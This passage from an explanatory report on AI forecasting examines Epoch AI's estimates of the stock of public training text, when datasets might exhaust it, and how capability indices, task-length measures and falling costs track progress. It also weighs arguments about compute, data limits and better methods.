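If the exponent were known to be 0.3, the uncertainty about compute would give a range of only 32% to 39%. When the exponent is small, even a threefold error in compute changes the loss by less than a fifth. Uncertainty about the exponent widens the range to 25–49%.

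That range is still too narrow, because the example assumes an exact formula for converting loss into success, and real conversions are unreliable. Hu and colleagues tested an S-shaped formula whose error was about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on repeat runs of familiar ones.

The last step of the forecast, from success rate to practical value, has no formula. A rise from 12% to 36% could be valuable in a job where someone can check the result in seconds, but worthless where each failure takes an hour to find.

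### How much public text exists

The first step is easier to examine, because it mostly involves counting. At Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have written and made public. They took Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and combined three numbers:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page / bytes per token

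Villalobos and colleagues' central figures were 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, which give about 440 trillion tokens. The number of pages was the least certain, with a range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Their simulation, which drew on the whole range of each number, gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Developers can also increase the effective amount of data by repeating text. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggested that this could multiply it by as much as 15, but only with far more passes than developers normally make, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five.

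For example, if a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, there are about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. A threefold gain from repetition brings the effective stock to about 300 trillion, which is Epoch AI's published estimate, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Two thirds of the effective stock in this example comes from repeating the same text.

Villalobos and colleagues also checked the total using the number of internet users. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up the uploads from each year gave about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including private messages and closed platforms. This is an upper limit for public text, and the estimate for the searchable web is well below it.

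Newly written text barely changes the forecast of when training sets will use the whole stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the stock grows by 0% to 10% a year, while the largest training sets had been growing by 140% a year. If the stock grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for ten years, it would be fully used only about one year later.

### When developers would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. First, they fitted a trend to the training sets of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, which had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. The 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude corresponds to growth of 1.9 to 3.0 times. Second, they projected the compute of the largest training run and applied the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter:

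D = √(20 × C / 6)

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10^26 operations uses about 41 trillion tokens. "Will We Run Out of Data?" gives equal weight to two projections of dataset size, one based on past growth in datasets and the other on expected growth in training compute. It estimates an 80% chance that developers will reach the full stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training on the full stock would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

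A simpler calculation gives similar dates. If training sets grow by a constant factor g each year, the time until they reach the stock S is:

years = log(S / D₀) / log(g)

D₀ is the size of the largest training set at the start, taken here as the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3 in April 2024. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, they would reach the low estimate of the stock after 2.1 years (roughly May 2026), the central estimate after 3.3 years (roughly July 2027) and the high estimate after 4.6 years (roughly November 2028).

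| Growth per year | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.7 years | 7.4 years | 10.4 years |
| 2.5× | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.7× | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |

If demand for training data grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date when demand reaches it by only two and a half years. Slower growth in demand has a larger effect. At 1.5-fold a year, the central estimate of that date moves from 2027 to 2031.

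Text also runs out sooner if developers train beyond the Chinchilla ratio to make their models cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use the full stock by 2027 if they trained at five times the Chinchilla ratio, and by 2025 if they trained at 100 times. They thought the higher ratio could maximise profits under some assumptions about demand. No developer has disclosed a 2025 training run that used close to 300 trillion tokens of human text.

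### The forecast that high-quality text would run out

An earlier Epoch AI forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave much closer dates. It projected that developers would use up high-quality language data before 2026. Its two methods gave median dates in early and mid-2024, with 90% intervals only about two years wide. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040.

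The 2022 estimate put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3's training set passed that in April 2024, so the forecast literally came true. But developers went on to train on more than 30 trillion tokens, and their models kept improving. The forecast was wrong about what counts as high-quality text. It was based on the assumption that good training data had to be about half books, papers and other curated writing, which is scarce.

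The estimated stock of training text rose from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion because of two findings and other changes in method. Carefully filtered web pages proved to train models as well as curated collections did, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that developers could repeat text several times with little loss in model performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five. If training datasets grow 2.5 times a year, a stock 30 times larger lasts 3.7 years longer. The median date for exhausting the stock accordingly moved from 2024 to 2028.

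The narrow intervals in 2022 covered uncertainty about quantities in the model, such as the growth rate. They left out the possibility that the definition of usable text was wrong, which was the larger source of error. The 2024 interval is wider, but it also depends on current ideas about filtering and repeating data.

The 2022 paper was much more cautious about the consequences. It put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of members of the research team. The team expected developers to find ways to use data more efficiently once they had a reason to look.

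### Dataset sizes since 2024

Growth of 2.5 times a year was an accurate forecast for the first year after Llama 3. It implied 37.5 trillion tokens by April 2025, and that month Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion according to Epoch AI's dataset list. The same rate implied 94 trillion tokens by April 2026, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of the two models DeepSeek released that month, and Microsoft (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data.

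Over the two years, the disclosed sizes grew by about 1.5 times a year, with all the growth in the first year. If developers continue at that pace from 33 trillion tokens, they will reach 300 trillion in late 2031. If they return to 2.5 times a year, they will reach it in autumn 2028. Both dates are within Epoch AI's original interval. Epoch AI's current figure for the long-run growth of language datasets, 3.7 times a year, would have implied about 205 trillion tokens by April 2026.

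These comparisons cover only models whose developers publish the number of training tokens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly don't, and their training sets may be larger. Some published lists also contain guesses. Epoch AI's list gives 6.2 trillion tokens for xAI's Grok-1, while a tracker by Tramel (2026) marks the number as undisclosed. Epoch AI's list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, far more than for any other model, but that figure appears to be inferred from the model's training compute.

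By the central estimate, 33 trillion tokens is only about a third of the distinct usable text, so the pause in the growth of disclosed dataset sizes isn't good evidence that text has run out. Developers may prefer stricter filters, or they may get more from using compute elsewhere.

Training compute has grown in line with the 2024 forecast. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growth of five times a year from there would reach the forecast level of 5 × 10^28 in mid-2028. Some of the compute that did not go into more text has gone into reinforcement learning. Open models have also grown, from 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3 to 1.6 trillion in the larger DeepSeek-V4 and 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes, though these models use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

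### Predictions of loss, scores and a slowdown

Predictions of a single model's loss have the best record. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers make such predictions under the best possible conditions, since they control the data, the architecture and the training method. They also choose which predictions to publish, and might withhold a failed one to avoid embarrassment.

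Predictions of test scores have been less accurate. GPT-4's report describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 did very well. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI checked how well earlier results would have predicted the scores of models with ten times more compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for an average over many tasks and 18 for individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, so a forecaster can roughly predict a model's overall performance without knowing which tasks it will do well on.

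Human forecasters have underestimated progress as well. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI models would have achieved by June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best model reached 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on the MMLU exam questions, and the best model reached 67.5%. The mathematics result came from a Google model with extra training on technical text and a better way of using its answers. Forecasters could not have predicted these improvements from the trend in earlier scores.

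When the 2024 estimate came out, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote it, told Fortune (2024) that the field might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up the available human writing. Around the start of 2025, Elon Musk said that developers had exhausted all human data for AI training, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both men and disputes their claims, arguing that AI's relationship with data is becoming more dynamic, contextual and private.

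Sutskever's remark fits the disclosed dataset sizes fairly well, since they have hardly changed since the spring of 2025. But capability growth did not slow down. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024, and by another 20 in the next 18 months. Besiroglu's warning is harder to judge because it was conditional, and developers have not yet used up the available data.

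### What a capability index measures

A single test is a poor guide to long-term progress because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 tests into one scale. It treats each test as having a difficulty and each model as having a capability, and it fits both at once with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on that test. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them through shared tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 points to GPT-5 (August 2025).

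According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for models that don't reason at length before answering was 6 points a year, but over an earlier period, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects both reasoning and everything else that changed between the periods, including spending.

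The table sets the index against the number of pretraining tokens for some models with open weights.

| Model | Release | Pretraining tokens | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 122.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 15 trillion | 139.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 133.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 139.6 |
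| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 149.2 |

The scores of three models trained on the same number of tokens span 17 points. Llama 4 Maverick used twice as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 and got the same score. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model. Further training, mainly reinforcement learning, added nearly seven points within a month. The other models also differ in size, architecture and text quality, so the table can't show how much more tokens would have changed any one model's score. But a forecaster who knew only the token counts would have predicted the scores badly.

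### Extending a trend without a data law

A forecaster can avoid the first three steps entirely by fitting a line to the index itself:

index = a + b × time

Extrapolating a capability index over time doesn't require estimating the stock of text or a scaling exponent, or converting loss into capability. It works as long as all the causes of progress together keep producing the same gain each year. Because the method tracks time instead of measuring compute, data, better methods and money separately, a slowdown in one can go unnoticed if another speeds up. For example, disclosed training sets stopped growing in 2025, but the index kept rising.

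METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses task length similarly. It measures how long people take to complete various tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length has grown exponentially, so Epoch AI works with its logarithm, which rises in roughly a straight line. In 2025 METR estimated that the length had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a length of one hour would grow to 3.3 hours in a year, or to 5.3 hours if the doubling time fell to five months.

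Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI warns that index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

The best score in April 2024 was 127.6. A forecaster who extended the old trend of 8 points a year from there would have predicted about 145 for June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The forecast would have been more than a year behind, and the forecaster could not have foreseen this from the earlier scores.

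Forecasters can't tell from a line through past scores why the pace changed, so they can't tell whether it will last. Nor can they use the line to predict what would happen if investors halved their spending or developers used up the public web, because its equation includes neither spending nor data. A scaling law includes data and compute, so forecasters can in principle use it for such predictions. But they would also have missed the change in 2024 if they had used the scaling laws for pretraining, because much of that change came from training and reasoning that happen after pretraining.

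Scores are also hard to translate into practical usefulness. METR's measure has a natural unit, but a model that succeeds half the time on a four-hour task may be of little use to a company that needs the task done every time. An index point has no practical meaning on its own, and the tests behind the index favour work that a computer can mark.

### The falling cost of a given score

Falling prices are another sign of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another analysis, by Erol and colleagues, which found that the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one collection of mathematics problems and 3.23 a year on another.

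A job that costs $100 today would cost about $11 in a year at the lower of Epoch AI's two rates and about 11 cents at the higher rate.

Prices fall for many reasons, including better chips, smaller models trained for longer, and competition between suppliers, so a price trend does not directly measure how much a model learned from its data. It can help forecast when an existing ability will become cheap enough for a new use, but not when a model will first be able to do something new.

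AI capabilities quickly become available on cheaper hardware. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

### From scores to real work

The last step is the hardest, and there is little direct evidence on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

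A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of what a particular employer needs.

Scores on difficult tests give a quite different impression. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mathematics problems have definite answers and include all the information needed to solve them, whereas an employee often has to work out what the problem is.

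Epoch AI's test is limited because it covers one organisation's work and Epoch AI set the standard itself. The same models might already do well enough for companies with simpler or more repetitive tasks. Still, the result shows why an employer could not tell from a forecast of 170 index points by some date whether to expect an assistant or a replacement.

### The case for continued scaling

Forecasters who agree on how capabilities have grown still disagree about why. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that using more compute, both to train models and to run them, is what fundamentally allows capabilities to advance. On this view, algorithms and data matter too, but compute is the best single predictor of future capabilities. The compute trend has held since 2020, and the index has risen with it.

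Developers' accounts give this view some support. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so it evidently still considers pretraining worth the expense. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

The argument's weakness is that any two quantities that rise over time will appear related, and spending, the number of researchers and the quality of training methods all rose over the same years. The acceleration of 2024 is also hard to explain with a simple compute law, since it roughly coincides with a change in how developers used compute. Long reasoning and reinforcement learning do use more compute, so a supporter can count them as part of the same trend, but past pretraining curves would then no longer be a guide to the size of the gains.

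### The case for a limit set by data

The argument for a data limit rests on the Chinchilla formula, in which the data term stops falling once developers have used the whole stock of text, even if they keep enlarging their models. With 300 trillion tokens and the re-fitted constants, that term is about 0.011, so a model of any size would have a loss at least that far above the floor. Reaching that loss with the usual balance of model size and data would take about 80 times the compute of a balanced run on 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that larger models could provide the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than three years.

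Other sources of human text would not postpone a shortage of training text for long. Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, but using all of that text would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. It would also violate people's privacy, and the text belongs to competing companies. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and produce only 70 trillion words. Images and video would add the equivalent of about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens respectively, which Villalobos and colleagues consider too little to prevent a shortage.

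However, this limit applies only to a single pass through human text with fixed training methods. The 2024 paper concludes that developers will probably get past the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training.

### The case for better methods

Others attribute capability growth to algorithms, model-generated data, and longer reasoning. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5 (95% interval 1.3 to 6.3). Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this would be equivalent to having 12.5 times as much compute each year. Nobody knows how much of the algorithmic gain comes from using data more efficiently, which is the part that would help when text runs short.

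Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that its training recipe matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic then used ten times more compute and reports predicting text clearly better than every open pretrained model. Those later results measure prediction error, so they are weak evidence of how the models would perform as agents or after reinforcement learning.

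Models can also supply very large amounts of text. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, about three times the length of Llama 3's training set in words. Most of that output is useless for training, but developers now generate synthetic text for that purpose. Arcee, an American developer, used more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity Large model, according to VentureBeat. Developers haven't settled on one approach, however. Microsoft chose to train on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data.

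The strongest evidence for this position is that since 2024, disclosed training sets have levelled off while capability growth has sped up. The main doubt is how widely the new methods apply. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and the index includes many tests of that kind. If future gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming, the index could keep rising by 14 points a year while performance on the kind of work Epoch AI tested improves much more slowly.
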